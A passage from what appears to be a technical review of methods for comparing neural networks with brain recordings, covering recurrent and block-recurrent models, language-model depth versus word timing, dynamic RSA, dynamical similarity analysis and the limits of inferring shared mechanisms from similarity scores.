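The only real difference in a recurrent network is that F is the same at every step. Liao and Poggio pointed out that a residual network whose blocks all share their weights is exactly a recurrent network "unrolled", or written out step by step. Its layers are then the states of a single layer at successive time steps. When Liao and Poggio trained such networks on CIFAR-10, the networks kept most of their accuracy despite sharing weights.

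Any recurrent network that runs for a limited number of steps has an equivalent feedforward network, but van Bergen and Kriegeskorte stress that not every deep feedforward network can be compressed into a recurrent one. Compression works only where the network can usefully apply the same function repeatedly. Whether a trained network's layers do this is an empirical question.

Residual image classifiers consist of a few stages, and the size of the activation pattern changes from one stage to the next. In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) argued that the blocks within a stage all refine the same features, and that the network moves to more abstract features only between stages. This would explain why deleting a block usually does little damage. In a 15-layer VGG network, which has no residual connections, deleting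 any layer reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about chance.

They tested the idea on a 50-layer network with 5,000 images. In the first three of its four stages, the average difference between the blocks' outputs and the stage's eventual values was close to zero, and the spread of these differences shrank from block to block. The shrinking spread is weaker evidence than it seems if the eventual values are the output of the last block, because a ten-step random walk also tends to be closer to its end point after nine steps than after one.

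Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, provided a better test, because they compared each update with the direction that would reduce the network's error. If 𝓛 is the error and the update is small, then

𝓛(h_i + F_i(h_i)) ≈ 𝓛(h_i) + F_i(h_i) · ∂𝓛/∂h_i

The last term is negative when the update points in a direction that lowers the error. On average, it was negative for all the blocks, most clearly for the later ones. But in two of the four designs tested, the first few blocks changed the pattern by up to twice its own length, and deleting them ruined the network's performance. So early blocks can build new features, while later blocks mostly refine what is there, and only the refinement looks much like a single system settling over time.

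Jastrzębski and colleagues also found that naively sharing weights between blocks made the activations explode and the network overfit, although simple fixes helped. Liao and Poggio shared weights successfully, but their networks also performed worse when all the steps shared the statistics used to rescale activations. Computing separate statistics for each step restored performance, so their successful networks didn't follow exactly the same rule at every step.

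Ordinary residual networks also differ from a brain area because they receive the picture only at the first step, whereas a person looking at a photograph continues to receive it. In addition, every block has its own weights, while the connections in the visual cortex hardly change within 200 milliseconds. The 2016 object study, which produced the best-known timing result, used a network with AlexNet's design. That network has no residual connections, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

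### Repeated blocks in vision transformers

Transformers have residual connections throughout, and their activation patterns stay the same size from the first layer to the last. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, 2025) tested how far a few repeated layers could replace a vision transformer's layers. Its maps of the similarity between layers showed a few contiguous phases, but couldn't alone show that a phase repeats one computation.

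They therefore trained a substitute for the 12-layer version of DINOv2, with one block per phase. Each block runs as many times as its phase has layers. The substitute had to reproduce DINOv2's activations after every layer. With two blocks it reached 81.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, and with three 83.0%, compared with 84.5% for the original. In a separate test, exchanging layers within a phase preserved accuracy, but exchanging them between phases made the model collapse.

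This is good evidence that much of the network's depth can be rewritten as repetition, but weaker evidence that training produces a brain-like process, because untrained vision transformers were even easier to imitate this way than trained ones. The repetition also isn't exact. Giving each block information about which layer it was replacing raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.2% at an intermediate stage of development, so the best rule depends on the step.

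Training each block only to predict the next layer from the correct current one gave an accuracy of 3.9%, because small errors build up once the model has to run on its own output. Similarly, a model of the brain that predicts each moment well from the recorded moment before may not be able to produce the whole time course by itself.

*One Block, Multiple Depths* (Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) went further and used a single block at every depth. Each transformer block has an attention part, which combines information from different patches, and a feedforward part, which processes each patch separately. In the full model, the attention part is the same at every depth, but the feedforward part is a blend of four sets of weights in proportions that depend on depth.

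| Small vision transformer trained on ImageNet | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One identical block at all 12 steps | 70.6% |
| One block with depth-dependent blending | 78.2% |
| 12 separate layers | 79.9% |

The blend depends only on depth, so the extra weights can help only by letting the steps differ. A strictly repeated rule therefore loses about nine percentage points, and a rule that changes with depth recovers most of them. In a larger model, the blended version slightly outperformed separate layers, 83.0% to 82.8%.

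This suggests that, in comparisons with the brain, depth is partly like time within one area and partly like moving from one area to another. A later peak for a deeper layer could reflect either. Depth also has no natural unit of time. After suitable training, one version of Bulat and colleagues' model can run with different numbers of steps, which sample the same path from start to finish more or less finely.

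### Depth and word order in language models

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, noted that a vision transformer has no time axis. They supplied one in two ways, by feeding a sequence of video frames through one layer and by treating successive layers as time. The world changes between steps only in the first case.

Language models have the same two axes. Word order corresponds to real time, since a listener hears one word after another. Depth is the series of layers that the model computes for each word, and researchers compare it with the milliseconds after that word begins. Mamba and RecurrentGemma have dynamics only across words. Within a single word, they too compute their layers once, in sequence. Their deeper layers match brain activity best at later times, but this doesn't show whether recurrence helps to explain the brain's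 response to a single word.

The two axes are hard to separate in recordings of natural speech. Raugel and colleagues' dataset contains about 270,000 words in 30 hours of listening, so a new word began every 0.4 seconds on average. The match between models and brain rose around 0.4 seconds after a word began, when the listener was often already hearing the next word.

In language models trained to predict the next word, a deep layer's activations for one word carry information about the word that follows. The layer's match with brain activity could therefore peak late because the brain has moved on to the next word, even if it did no deeper processing of the first. Part of the apparent match between depth and latency would then come from word order.

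Raugel and colleagues tested the effect of predictability by sorting words by how predictable each one was from the words before it. This doesn't rule out that the deep layers' late peaks come from the next word. Sorting words by how well the model could predict the word after each one would be a more direct test. If the late peaks disappeared whenever the model's guess about the next word was wrong, they would come from the next word.

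Depth alone isn't enough to produce the match either. Llama 3.2 has the same layers whether it receives one word or a thousand, yet its match depended on context. Without context, the model gives a word the same patterns every time it occurs, whereas a listener's response also depends on the story so far.

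## How are networks with dynamics compared with brain recordings?

Each layer of a recurrent network produces a new activation pattern at every time step, so it has a sequence of RDMs, as a brain region does. To compare the two sequences, an analyst has to decide how long signals take to travel between layers and how many milliseconds each step represents. Some newer methods compare the rules by which each system's activity changes instead of matching RDMs moment by moment.

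### Running a recurrent network over time

To run a recurrent network on a photograph, the computer holds the picture at the input and keeps updating the layers. The unrolling scheme determines which earlier activity each layer can use at each step. Kietzmann, Spoerer and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrence is required to capture the representational dynamics*, used this rule:

H_n(t) = [B_n H_(n−1)(t − 1) + L_n H_n(t − 1) + T_n H_(n+1)(t − 1) + b_n]₊

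Here H_n(t) is the activity of layer n at step t. The weights B_n apply to input from the layer below, L_n to input from the same layer, and T_n to input from the layer above. The constant b_n is a bias, and the brackets with a plus sign replace negative values with zero.

A signal takes one time step to cross each connection, so the picture reaches layer 1 at step 1 and layer 6 at step 6. Kietzmann and colleagues matched layers 2, 4 and 6 to early, intermediate and late visual areas. They treated each step as 5 milliseconds and assumed the first signals reach these areas 50, 60 and 70 milliseconds, respectively, after the picture appears.

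| First arrival of input | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the layer below | 50 ms | 60 ms | 70 ms |
| From the same layer | 55 ms | 65 ms | 75 ms |
| From the layer above | 60 ms | 70 ms | 80 ms |

Time can be counted separately in each layer, starting when the layer's first input arrives, so that all the layers start at the same time step. Input from below then takes no time, lateral input takes one step and top-down input takes two. Kietzmann and colleagues programmed their networks this way because it is easier and gives the same results.

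Some schemes can't be converted like this. Some models compute the feedforward sweep instantly and let feedback arrive after one step instead of two. If such a model were converted to a single clock for all layers, with one step for each feedforward connection, its feedback would take no time.

The delay of 10 milliseconds between areas is a low estimate from earlier research. Its exact value matters less when the network is trained on brain data, because training can adjust the weights to slow a response down. If an analyst instead chooses the step length that makes an already trained network best fit the recordings, the step length is another fitted parameter, and the fit needs to be tested on separate data.

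### RDM sequences from three visual regions

Kietzmann and colleagues recorded MEG from 15 people, in two sessions each, as they viewed the 92 pictures from the 2008 comparison of humans and monkeys. Each picture was shown for half a second. The researchers used a model of each person's cortex to estimate the activity in V1 to V3, in intermediate areas around V4 and the lateral occipital cortex, and in late areas in the inferior temporal and parahippocampal cortex. They then computed an RDM for each region at each moment.

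To follow individual features, they modelled each RDM as a weighted sum of hypothesis RDMs and measured how much variance each hypothesis explained beyond the others. Low-level features appeared in V1 to V3 from about 40 milliseconds and peaked at about 100. The distinction between human faces and everything else peaked at about 130 milliseconds in all three regions.

The distinction between animate and inanimate objects took about 100 milliseconds to move backward from the late areas to the intermediate ones. It peaked in the late areas at about 160 milliseconds, was gone by about 200, and peaked in the intermediate areas at about 260, with a weaker return in the late areas.

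MEG locates signals imprecisely, so activity from one region can leak into the estimate for another. This leakage has no delay, so if it were strong, the peak in the late areas at 160 milliseconds should have appeared in the intermediate areas at the same time.

The researchers also applied Granger causality to the RDMs, using those from 120 to 20 milliseconds earlier as each region's past. Forward influence emerged around 70 milliseconds. Influence from intermediate to early areas peaked just after 110 milliseconds. Influence from late to intermediate areas peaked at about 140 milliseconds and again at about 260, when animacy appeared in the intermediate areas.

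### Training networks to reproduce the sequences

Kietzmann and colleagues then trained networks on the brain data themselves. The training set contained 141,000 new photographs from 61 categories that covered nearly all of the 92 pictures. For two photographs from categories a and b, the error at each step and in each matched layer was

(network distance − brain distance between a and b)² / variance of the brain RDM at that moment

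Dividing by the variance kept time points where the distances varied widely from dominating the training. The networks were also trained to name the categories, and this objective was weighted heavily at the start of training and only lightly by the end.

They compared recurrent networks with feedforward networks whose units could ramp up their activity. The recurrent networks had 4.0 million parameters, and the two ramping versions had 3.0 and 4.3 million. For each region, they averaged the distances over all pairs of pictures at each moment and correlated the resulting curve with the same curve from held-out MEG data.

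| Region | Ramping feedforward networks | Recurrent networks |
|---|---|---|
| V1 to V3 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Intermediate areas | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Late areas | 0.47 | 0.97 |

These well-known figures compare average distances, so they don't measure how well the networks match the brain's arrangement of the pictures. If a brain region puts two pairs of pictures at distances of 0.2 and 0.8 and a network puts them at 0.8 and 0.2, the averages are identical. The average also depends on noise, because correlation distances drift towards 1 when the signal is weak. Part of what the recurrent networks reproduced so well may therefore be changes in the quality of the recording.

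The stricter test correlated the network's RDM with the brain's RDM at each moment and averaged the correlations over time. The recurrent networks were again significantly better in all three regions. They also predicted fMRI RDMs from the same people better, and named objects in new photographs more accurately (73.9% correct, against about 64%).

Ordinary AlexNet and VGG-16, with one fixed RDM per layer, matched the MEG sequences less well than the recurrent networks did. Over the whole period, layer 5 of AlexNet best matched V1 to V3, and layer 2 best matched both the intermediate and the late areas, which is the reverse of the usual order.

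### What the ramping control adds

A plain feedforward network would have made the comparison too easy, since its distances never change. Kietzmann and colleagues therefore gave each unit a connection to itself:

H_n(t) = [B_n H_(n−1)(t − 1) + w_n H_n(t − 1) + b_n]₊

With a constant input of 1 and w = 0.5, a unit's activity rises from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and levels off at 2. Training can set w to zero, which makes the network an ordinary feedforward one. Any advantage of the recurrent network over this control must come from something other than gradual build-up within each unit.

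But this control is limited, because ramping can't change the geometry of the first layer. All the units in a layer share the same w and the input image stays the same, so ramping multiplies the first layer's entire pattern by one number, which doesn't affect correlation distance. The geometry can change over time only in later layers, where biases and thresholds stop the units from scaling together. The average distances in the ramping networks did vary, so the geometry of the later layers changed somewhat.

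Real neurons can also change their responses without signals from other neurons. Many respond strongly at first and then adapt, at different speeds. A control network whose units each had their own speed, and could adapt as well as ramp, would show how much of the recurrent network's advantage depends on signals between units.

Matching the number of parameters doesn't match the amount of computation either. The ramping networks apply six layers of filters no matter how long they run, whereas the recurrent networks combine their activity again through lateral and top-down connections at every step. As van Bergen and Kriegeskorte noted, any recurrent network that runs for a limited time has a feedforward equivalent, so "required" in the title can only apply to a comparison with feedforward networks of similar size.

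### What training on brain data leaves open

Training a network on brain recordings shows what its architecture can reproduce, but not that a recurrent network would develop the same dynamics from learning a visual task alone. Kietzmann and colleagues also trained their networks to recognize objects, but they trained them directly to match the distances between brain responses at every moment.

A good score on the held-out test also doesn't show that a network can place a category it had no brain data for. The networks had never seen the 92 test pictures, and each network was compared with MEG sessions that had played no part in its training. But the training targets came from the same people's responses to the same 92 pictures, averaged within categories, and most of the 61 categories contained only one of those pictures. A network could therefore do well by learning where each category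 belongs in the brain's RDMs.

The researchers also weakened the lateral or top-down connections in the trained networks by randomly blocking a growing share of their signals. They called this virtual cooling, after experiments that cool brain tissue to silence it. Both kinds of connection mattered for reproducing the MEG sequences, although the late areas depended less on top-down input. This shows that the networks used their recurrent connections. Testing whether the brain uses its recurrent connections in the same way would require a real cooling experiment.

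### Later models with feedback

*Reconstructing feedback representations in the ventral visual pathway* (Al-Tahan and Mohsenzadeh, 2021) models feedback without recurrence, using an autoencoder. Six encoder layers compress a picture into a short code, and six decoder layers rebuild the picture from it. The decoder stands in for the brain's feedback, with deeper layers corresponding to later times.

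In MEG data from 15 people who viewed 156 pictures, the match with the decoder layers peaked at times ranging from 151 milliseconds for the layer next to the code to 204 milliseconds for the layer next to the rebuilt picture. Low-level information seemed to return late, as expected if feedback were reconstructing it. But the first encoder layer and the last decoder layer had similar RDMs and time courses, so a match with either at 200 milliseconds can't show whether the brain has rebuilt the low-level information or kept it. Kietzmann and colleagues found that low-level features stayed significant in V1 to V3 for as long as the picture was visible.

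Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Coding inspired convolutional networks can capture the neural dynamics*, tested a model with real feedback and no training on brain data. According to predictive coding, an influential theory of the brain, higher areas send predictions down to lower areas, and the system works to reduce the errors. The researchers added feedback connections to a trained VGG-16, which divided it into five stages. Each stage updates its activity e_n like this:

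e_n(t + 1) = f × input from below + b × prediction from above + (1 − f − b) × e_n(t) − α × error correction

The error correction changes e_n so that it better predicts the stage below. The input from below comes from the same iteration and the prediction from above comes from the previous one, so feedforward signals arrive instantly and feedback arrives after one step.

The EEG data came from 34 people. Half of the 242 pictures showed occluded, deformed or partial objects that people recognized much better than AlexNet did, and the other half were about equally easy for both. Guo and colleagues used ridge regression to predict the EEG signals from each stage, which is an encoding model, not RSA.

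With feedback, the first three stages predicted the EEG better than the same stages of ordinary VGG-16. The gain grew as the feedback weight rose from 0 to 0.5, which is good evidence that the feedback was responsible. The last two stages gained little or got worse. The last stage receives no feedback, which explains its result but not that of the stage before it.

Between about 170 and 220 milliseconds, the first three stages predicted responses to the difficult pictures better than to the easy ones. An earlier analysis of the experiment had found that brain activity differed between the two sets from 140 to 220 milliseconds. The better predictions for difficult pictures could simply reflect a clearer EEG signal. Predictions in this window also generally improved with further iterations, which is more informative because the EEG data stayed the same.

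Guo and colleagues describe the effects as moderate. Their study shows that feedback produces features useful for predicting the EEG, but they didn't match iterations to milliseconds, so they haven't shown that the model passes through its states in the same order as the brain.

### Comparing geometries at different times

An analyst who doesn't know how many milliseconds a model step represents can correlate the RDM from every step with the brain RDM from every time point. The results form a grid with model steps along one axis and brain time along the other. If the model goes through the same geometries as the brain but at an uneven speed, the highest correlations follow a curved line. If they form a horizontal or vertical stripe, one system is changing while the other stays much the same.

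The same calculation within one system shows how long a geometry lasts. The geometry can stay the same while the patterns change, so the result can differ from that of temporal generalization, which tests whether a classifier trained at one moment works at another. Suppose two sensors record the patterns (1, 0) for a dog and (−1, 0) for a car at 100 milliseconds, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) at 200. A classifier trained at 100 milliseconds fails at 200 because the information has moved to the other sensor, but the distance between the patterns is 2 at both times. With more pictures, the two RDMs would be identical if the whole arrangement moved in this way.

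The conditions of an RDM can also be moments in time instead of stimuli. This is useful for speech or film, where a system passes through thousands of states in response to one long input. In *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization*, Sarkar and Howard (2026) used this method on a network whose layers keep a compressed record of the recent past. The network learned to classify sequences of 81 symbols in an artificial language with letters, words and sentences. For each layer, they correlated the activation patterns at every pair of moments. Activations in early layers changed with almost every symbol, while deeper layers had large blocks of similar states that seemed to line up with words and sentences.

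Sarkar and Howard then scrambled the input at various scales, put the responses back in the original order, and correlated the new table of similarities with the old one. Deeper layers were sensitive to scrambling at longer scales, and the scale grew exponentially with depth. fMRI studies have found a comparable progression from early sensory areas to higher ones, but Sarkar and Howard didn't compare their tables with any from a brain.

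Such a comparison would need a baseline, because neighbouring moments are alike in any smooth signal, and tables from two unrelated systems therefore both have high values near the diagonal. The analyst can leave out pairs of moments that are close together, or shift one system's recording in time and check how much of the correlation remains.

### Dynamic RSA for moving stimuli

When the stimulus itself moves, the RDM that describes it also changes. For a set of dance videos, for example, the dancers' arm positions give one hypothesis RDM per frame. Ingmar de Vries and Moritz Wurm extended RSA to such cases in 2023 under the name dynamic RSA. The analyst compares the stimulus RDM M at each moment s with the brain RDM R at a fixed delay k, and averages over the video:

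similarity(k) = average over s of corr(M(s), R(s + k))

If the curve peaks at k = 100 milliseconds, brain activity reflects where the arms were 100 milliseconds earlier. A peak at k = −100 milliseconds means brain activity reflects where the arms will be 100 milliseconds later, which suggests prediction. A still photograph can't distinguish these cases because its RDM is the same at every moment.

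Smooth movement makes the peaks hard to interpret. Suppose the RDM for arm position correlates at 0.8 with itself 100 milliseconds later, and brain activity follows the arms with a delay of 100 milliseconds. Without noise, the correlation curve reaches 1 at the true delay, but it is also 0.8 at delays of 0 and 200 milliseconds. When features change together, as arm position and arm speed can, one may also produce a peak in the other's curve. The analyst therefore has to include the competing features in a regression and simulate the curve expected for a known delay.

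The stimulus RDMs can come from a network instead of a hypothesis. Even a feedforward network gives a different RDM for each frame of a video, but those RDMs change only because the video changes.

### Dynamical similarity analysis

All these methods compare states, so they can miss differences in how one state leads to the next. For example, suppose two systems add up evidence for an answer, starting from zero. System A keeps everything it has collected, x(t + 1) = x(t) + u(t), and receives inputs of 1, 1 and 1. System B loses half at each step, x(t + 1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t), and receives 1, 1.5 and 2. On one trial, noise adds 0.4 at the first step.

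| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trial, A and B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Disturbed trial, A | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Disturbed trial, B | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

If the inputs for the opposite answer have the opposite signs, the two systems' averages match for both answers. Their RDMs are then identical at every step, although one system retains information that the other loses. This difference appears only in what happens to the disturbance.

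Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) compares the rules of change directly. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced it in four steps:

1. Record many trajectories from each system.
2. Combine the measurements at each moment with those from a number of earlier moments. A single photograph of a pendulum at its lowest point doesn't show which way it is swinging, but two photographs in a row do.
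3. Reduce these long lists to r components, v, and find the matrix A that best predicts the next moment from the current one: v(t + 1) ≈ A v(t).
4. Compare the two systems' matrices after rotating one to fit the other as closely as possible:

d = min ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

The minimum is over all rotations and reflections C. The product C A₂ C⁻¹ translates a state of the first system into the second system's coordinates, advances it one step there, and translates the result back. The resulting distance is the Procrustes distance adapted to rules of change. The systems can have different numbers of units, but both fits must use the same r.

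To fit a linear rule to a nonlinear network, step 3 relies on a result from Koopman operator theory that any nonlinear system becomes linear when described by enough functions of its state, possibly infinitely many. The earlier measurements serve as a practical substitute for those functions.

Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on a case like the one in the table. They simulated 100 noisy networks of each of three types. One type settled into one of two stable states, one held any value it reached, and one drifted back to zero. They tuned the inputs so that the average trajectories were indistinguishable. The Procrustes distance between these averages couldn't separate the types, and RSA on them would fail for the same reason. With DSA, a classifier identified the types almost perfectly.

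The two measures disagreed in the opposite way on 240 recurrent networks trained to remember the last pulse on each of three channels. All the networks solve the task with eight stable states, arranged like the corners of a cube. Procrustes distance grouped them by architecture because the shapes of their trajectories differed. DSA gave nearly all pairs a distance close to zero, which is correct if the aim is to test whether the networks use the same dynamics.

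The example also shows why this method is hard to use with EEG and MEG. Averaging over trials removes the disturbances that distinguish A from B. Much of the noise in single trials comes from the sensors and has no effect on the brain's next state, so it makes the influence of past states appear to fade faster than it does. RSA may miss less than the example suggests. *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) notes that RSA can reveal some differences in dynamics when it compares trajectories aligned in time.

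### Separating dynamics from input

DSA fits one rule to everything that happens, including the effects of the input. Two systems with the same internal dynamics can therefore look different if they receive different inputs. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, address this by fitting two matrices:

x(t + 1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

A describes the internal dynamics and B describes the effect of the input u. In the example above, knowing the inputs would be enough to recover the values 1 for system A and 0.5 for system B.

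To test InputDSA, researchers simulated networks with 20 dimensions, of which the analysis could observe only two. In a sample run, the silhouette score for grouping networks by their internal dynamics was 0.94 with InputDSA and 0.60 with DSA. The comparison of internal dynamics was also robust when the researchers replaced the true inputs with noisy or merely related ones, but comparisons of the inputs' effects were more sensitive to the change.

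The method was applied to brain recordings from rats that heard clicks on both sides and turned towards the side with more clicks. An earlier study had estimated when each rat made its decision. After that point, internal activity lasted longer and the clicks influenced it less. A measure of how easily input could steer the activity fell by a median of 48%. This analysis compared periods within the same recordings, and the tests on artificial networks compared networks with each other, so neither shows how well the method can match a network to a brain.

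Visual cortex would be a difficult case. Huang and colleagues warn that the two matrices can be impossible to separate when the input depends on the system's own state. Feedback to a visual area is this kind of input, because it depends partly on what the area sent out a moment earlier. The method also assumes that inputs add to the activity, although some may multiply it.

### Do two systems follow the same rule?

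Dynamical systems theory has a precise definition of two systems that follow the same rule. They are topologically conjugate if one can relabel the states of one system so that its steps become the steps of the other. If f and g are the two rules and h is the relabelling, then

h(f(x)) = g(h(x))

Two dynamical systems are conjugate if the states of one can be relabelled as states of the other so that taking a step and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling and then taking a step. Ostrow and colleagues present dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) as a measure of how far two systems are from being conjugate. *Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) shows that DSA can either overstate or understate this distance.

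The distance d can be above zero for two conjugate systems, because the change of coordinates that relates them doesn't have to be a rotation. Suppose x₁ shrinks to 0.9 of its value at each step and x₂ to 0.5. If another analyst records y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₂, then y₁ becomes 0.9y₁ − 0.4y₂ at each step. The system is the same, but the squared entries of its matrix now add up to 1.22 instead of 1.06. A rotation never changes that sum, so d can't be zero.

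Ostrow and colleagues rescale the components before fitting, which removes linear distortions like this one as long as the fit keeps every direction. Nonlinear distortions are harder to remove. Godara and colleagues took ten versions of a simple equation, x → kx(1 − x), whose behaviour ranges from settling on one value to chaos. In one set of copies, they smoothly stretched and squeezed the scale of x, and DSA failed to identify these copies as the same systems.

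It can also treat systems as equivalent when they aren't conjugate. For example, a machine that reads out an endless series of coin tosses and one that reads out rolls of a die have equivalent Koopman operators, although no suitable relabelling turns one into the other. This failure would remain even with unlimited data and a perfect fit.

Godara and colleagues propose searching only over transformations that come from a relabelling of states. Their method recognized the distorted copies, but in every experiment they gave it a family of relabellings that included the right one. Nobody knows what family to search when comparing a network with a brain. If the family is too small, the method will miss real matches.

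*Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) notes that the number of earlier moments in step 2 needs tuning. That paper instead measures how much the noisy trajectories of one system would have to change to become those of the other, while preserving the order of events. The comparisons are also slow. Ostrow and colleagues needed at least 30 seconds for each one on a fast graphics processor. At 30 seconds each, the 28,680 pairs among 240 networks would take about ten days. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) aims to reduce the computing time, and InputDSA replaces the slow search for C with a direct solution.

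Even a correct comparison of dynamics describes the population as a whole. Bertram and colleagues selected small groups of neurons from recordings of the mouse retina and visual cortex. Some groups covered the full range of response types, and others contained clusters of neurons that responded alike. In nearly all the recordings, both kinds of group scored close to the maximum when compared with the full population, whether by RSA over time or by DSA.

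## Does a high similarity score mean a shared mechanism?

Two systems can get a high similarity score without sharing a mechanism, meaning the parts of a system and the steps by which those parts turn an input into an answer. An RSA score depends only on the distances between responses to a chosen set of stimuli, and two systems can produce nearly the same distances from different features of the stimuli or with differently organised units. Researchers nevertheless often treat a high score as evidence of a shared mechanism.

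### Different features, same distances

Suppose system A responds only to how glossy an object is, and system B only to how round it is. These are invented ratings:

| Object | Gloss (system A) | Roundness (system B) |
|---|---|---|
| balloon | 9 | 9 |
| light bulb | 8 | 7 |
| dog | 2 | 3 |
| stick | 1 | 1 |
| tennis ball | 1 | 9 |
| knife | 9 | 1 |

Among the first four objects, the glossier ones are also rounder, and the two systems' RDMs have a Spearman correlation of 1. With the balloon, stick, tennis ball and knife instead, the same two systems' RDMs have a correlation of −0.5.

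Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call the false match a mimic effect and its dependence on the stimuli a modulation effect. They produced both in VGG-16, using the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They trained one network on the ordinary photographs and others on copies with a single added pixel whose position indicated the class. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them correlated at more than 0.90 with the distances between classes in the network trained on ordinary photographs.

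The pixel networks learned to rely on the pixel alone. They classified the altered photographs perfectly but performed at about chance when the pixel was missing, whereas the normal network did equally well with and without it. Yet on the altered photographs, the RSA score between a pixel network and the normal one was about as high as the score between two normally trained networks. The score was low on the unaltered photographs. It was also much lower for pixel networks trained with the pixels in unrelated places, although those networks classified just as well.

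Nobody arranges real photographs to match a network's RDM, so the problem could be purely artificial. Dujmović and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments with brain recordings. In the first, they placed small white patches according to the RDM of monkey IT. A network that relied on the patches matched IT as well as a network trained on natural photographs did.

The second experiment used the 92 pictures from the 2008 comparison of humans and monkeys, and the pixels were placed without using brain data. The pixels for animate categories were close together and far from those for inanimate ones, and the pixels for faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies. Networks trained with these pixels matched human IT as well as normally trained networks did, and better than networks trained with randomly placed pixels.

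The RDM of a network that reads only such a pixel is in effect a hypothesis RDM for the category hierarchy, and IT groups these pictures by category, so the match is unsurprising. But it shows that any feature that follows the hierarchy could score well on these pictures. Comparing pictures within a category would be a stricter test. A pixel that is in the same place for every human face can't determine which faces are close together, so it couldn't explain the within-category agreement that Kriegeskorte and colleagues found between humans and monkeys.

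Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that such a confound caused any published match. Texture is one plausible confound. Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, cites evidence that people recognize objects by shape while convolutional networks often rely on texture. Storrs and colleagues nevertheless found that networks of the kinds that showed this preference matched human IT about equally well. If objects with similar textures also tend to have similar shapes, a brain that uses shape and a network that uses texture could have similar RDMs.

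### The choice of conditions

In most studies, nobody knows the correct arrangement of the stimuli, so it is hard to tell which choice of stimuli gives the wrong answer. Khaous and Wisniewski found an exception in vowels. Phoneticians can describe a vowel by the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which they measure from the recording. The distances between vowels on these two scales provide a reference RDM that is independent of the models under test.

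Khaous and Wisniewski compared this reference with 27 representations in 15 languages. Most came from speech and audio models, simple spectral features of the sound, or untrained networks. They were interested in the advantage of pre-trained models over spectral features, which was 0.0545 in RSA score. To see how much the choice of vowels matters, they repeatedly drew five of the 28 English vowel categories at random and measured this gap for each draw. The gaps from two draws differed by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the 0.0545 advantage. Two analysts using the same recordings and models but different vowels could therefore disagree about whether pre-training helps or hurts.

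Choosing vowels at random, which no linguist would do, explains only a small part of the problem. About four-fifths of the variation remained when the researchers allowed only sets of vowels as spread out as those of real languages.

The average gap moved by only 0.005 between five categories and 28, but larger sets make the ranking of the representations much more stable. The table gives the average correlation between the rankings from two random draws.

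| English vowel categories per draw | All 27 representations | 16 trained models and spectral features |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| 14 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Five categories give only ten pairwise distances. Spanish, Mandarin and Polish have about that many vowels, so an analyst who studies those languages can't get more distances by adding vowels. Rankings of languages were less stable than rankings of models, even in the full sets. Changing either the minimum length of a vowel recording or the distance formula scrambled the language rankings.

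Grouping the stimuli more coarsely also favours weak models. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged the 28 English categories into 12, the six weakest representations gained 0.12 on average and the six strongest only 0.03. In brain studies that average over whole categories, such as Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam's, which used eight categories per experiment, a model could therefore look closer to the brain than it would if the conditions were single pictures.

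The choice of which layer to report also affects the result. A deep model has many layers and a spectral feature has only one, so reporting each model's best layer gives deep models more chances to score well by luck. These extra chances accounted for 46% of the deep models' reported advantage. Comparisons that search for the layer most like a brain region have the same problem, unless the analyst chooses the layer using one set of stimuli and scores it on another.

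These sizes apply to vowels and may not carry over to photographs. The 0.146 figure also comes from English alone, the only language in the sample with enough categories for the test. But the variation couldn't be seen in the final RDMs, and none of the summary statistics Khaous and Wisniewski tried could replace a full list of the conditions.

### Many mechanisms fit one score

On a common philosophical account, a model explains a mechanism if the model's parts and the dependencies between them correspond to the parts and causes in the real system. Grujičić argues that RSA leaves such explanations underdetermined: several incompatible mechanisms fit the same evidence.

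A high similarity score is not enough to establish a shared mechanism, partly because the conclusion can change with the distance formula. Grujičić discusses a 2014 fMRI study by Fernando Ramírez and colleagues in which people saw faces turned to five angles. One hypothesis was that neurons in a face-sensitive region each prefer a single view. The other was that they respond alike to mirror-image views, such as faces turned 45 degrees to the left and right. The single-view hypothesis fitted the data better when the analysis used correlation distance, but the two hypotheses were indistinguishable when it used Euclidean distance.

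Correlation distance ignores the overall strength of a response, so an analyst who uses it to explain object recognition assumes that later brain areas don't use this strength to tell objects apart. This may be true, but a correlation between RDMs can't test it. Grujičić suggests checking whether systems that are similar by a given measure also make similar errors, as Bo and colleagues have since done, but regards changing the neural activity as the best test.

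Grujičić also makes the stronger claim that current convolutional networks don't count as possible explanations of object recognition. Their designers chose many features for engineering reasons, and the networks don't narrow down how the brain might code objects. This claim is harder to accept, because researchers can find out by intervention how a particular network recognizes a dog and then test that mechanism as a hypothesis about the brain. The underdetermination comes from the RSA comparison, so it doesn't rule out this use of networks.

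### Same distances, different units

RSA with Euclidean distances also doesn't measure how a layer divides information among its units. Bertram and colleagues tested how much this matters by training small convolutional networks to recognize handwritten digits. They trained half of the networks with an extra objective that made units with the same preferred digit respond more similarly. This produced groups of units that each specialized in one digit, whereas units in the ordinary networks responded to several digits to varying degrees. Both kinds of network were about 98.5% accurate.

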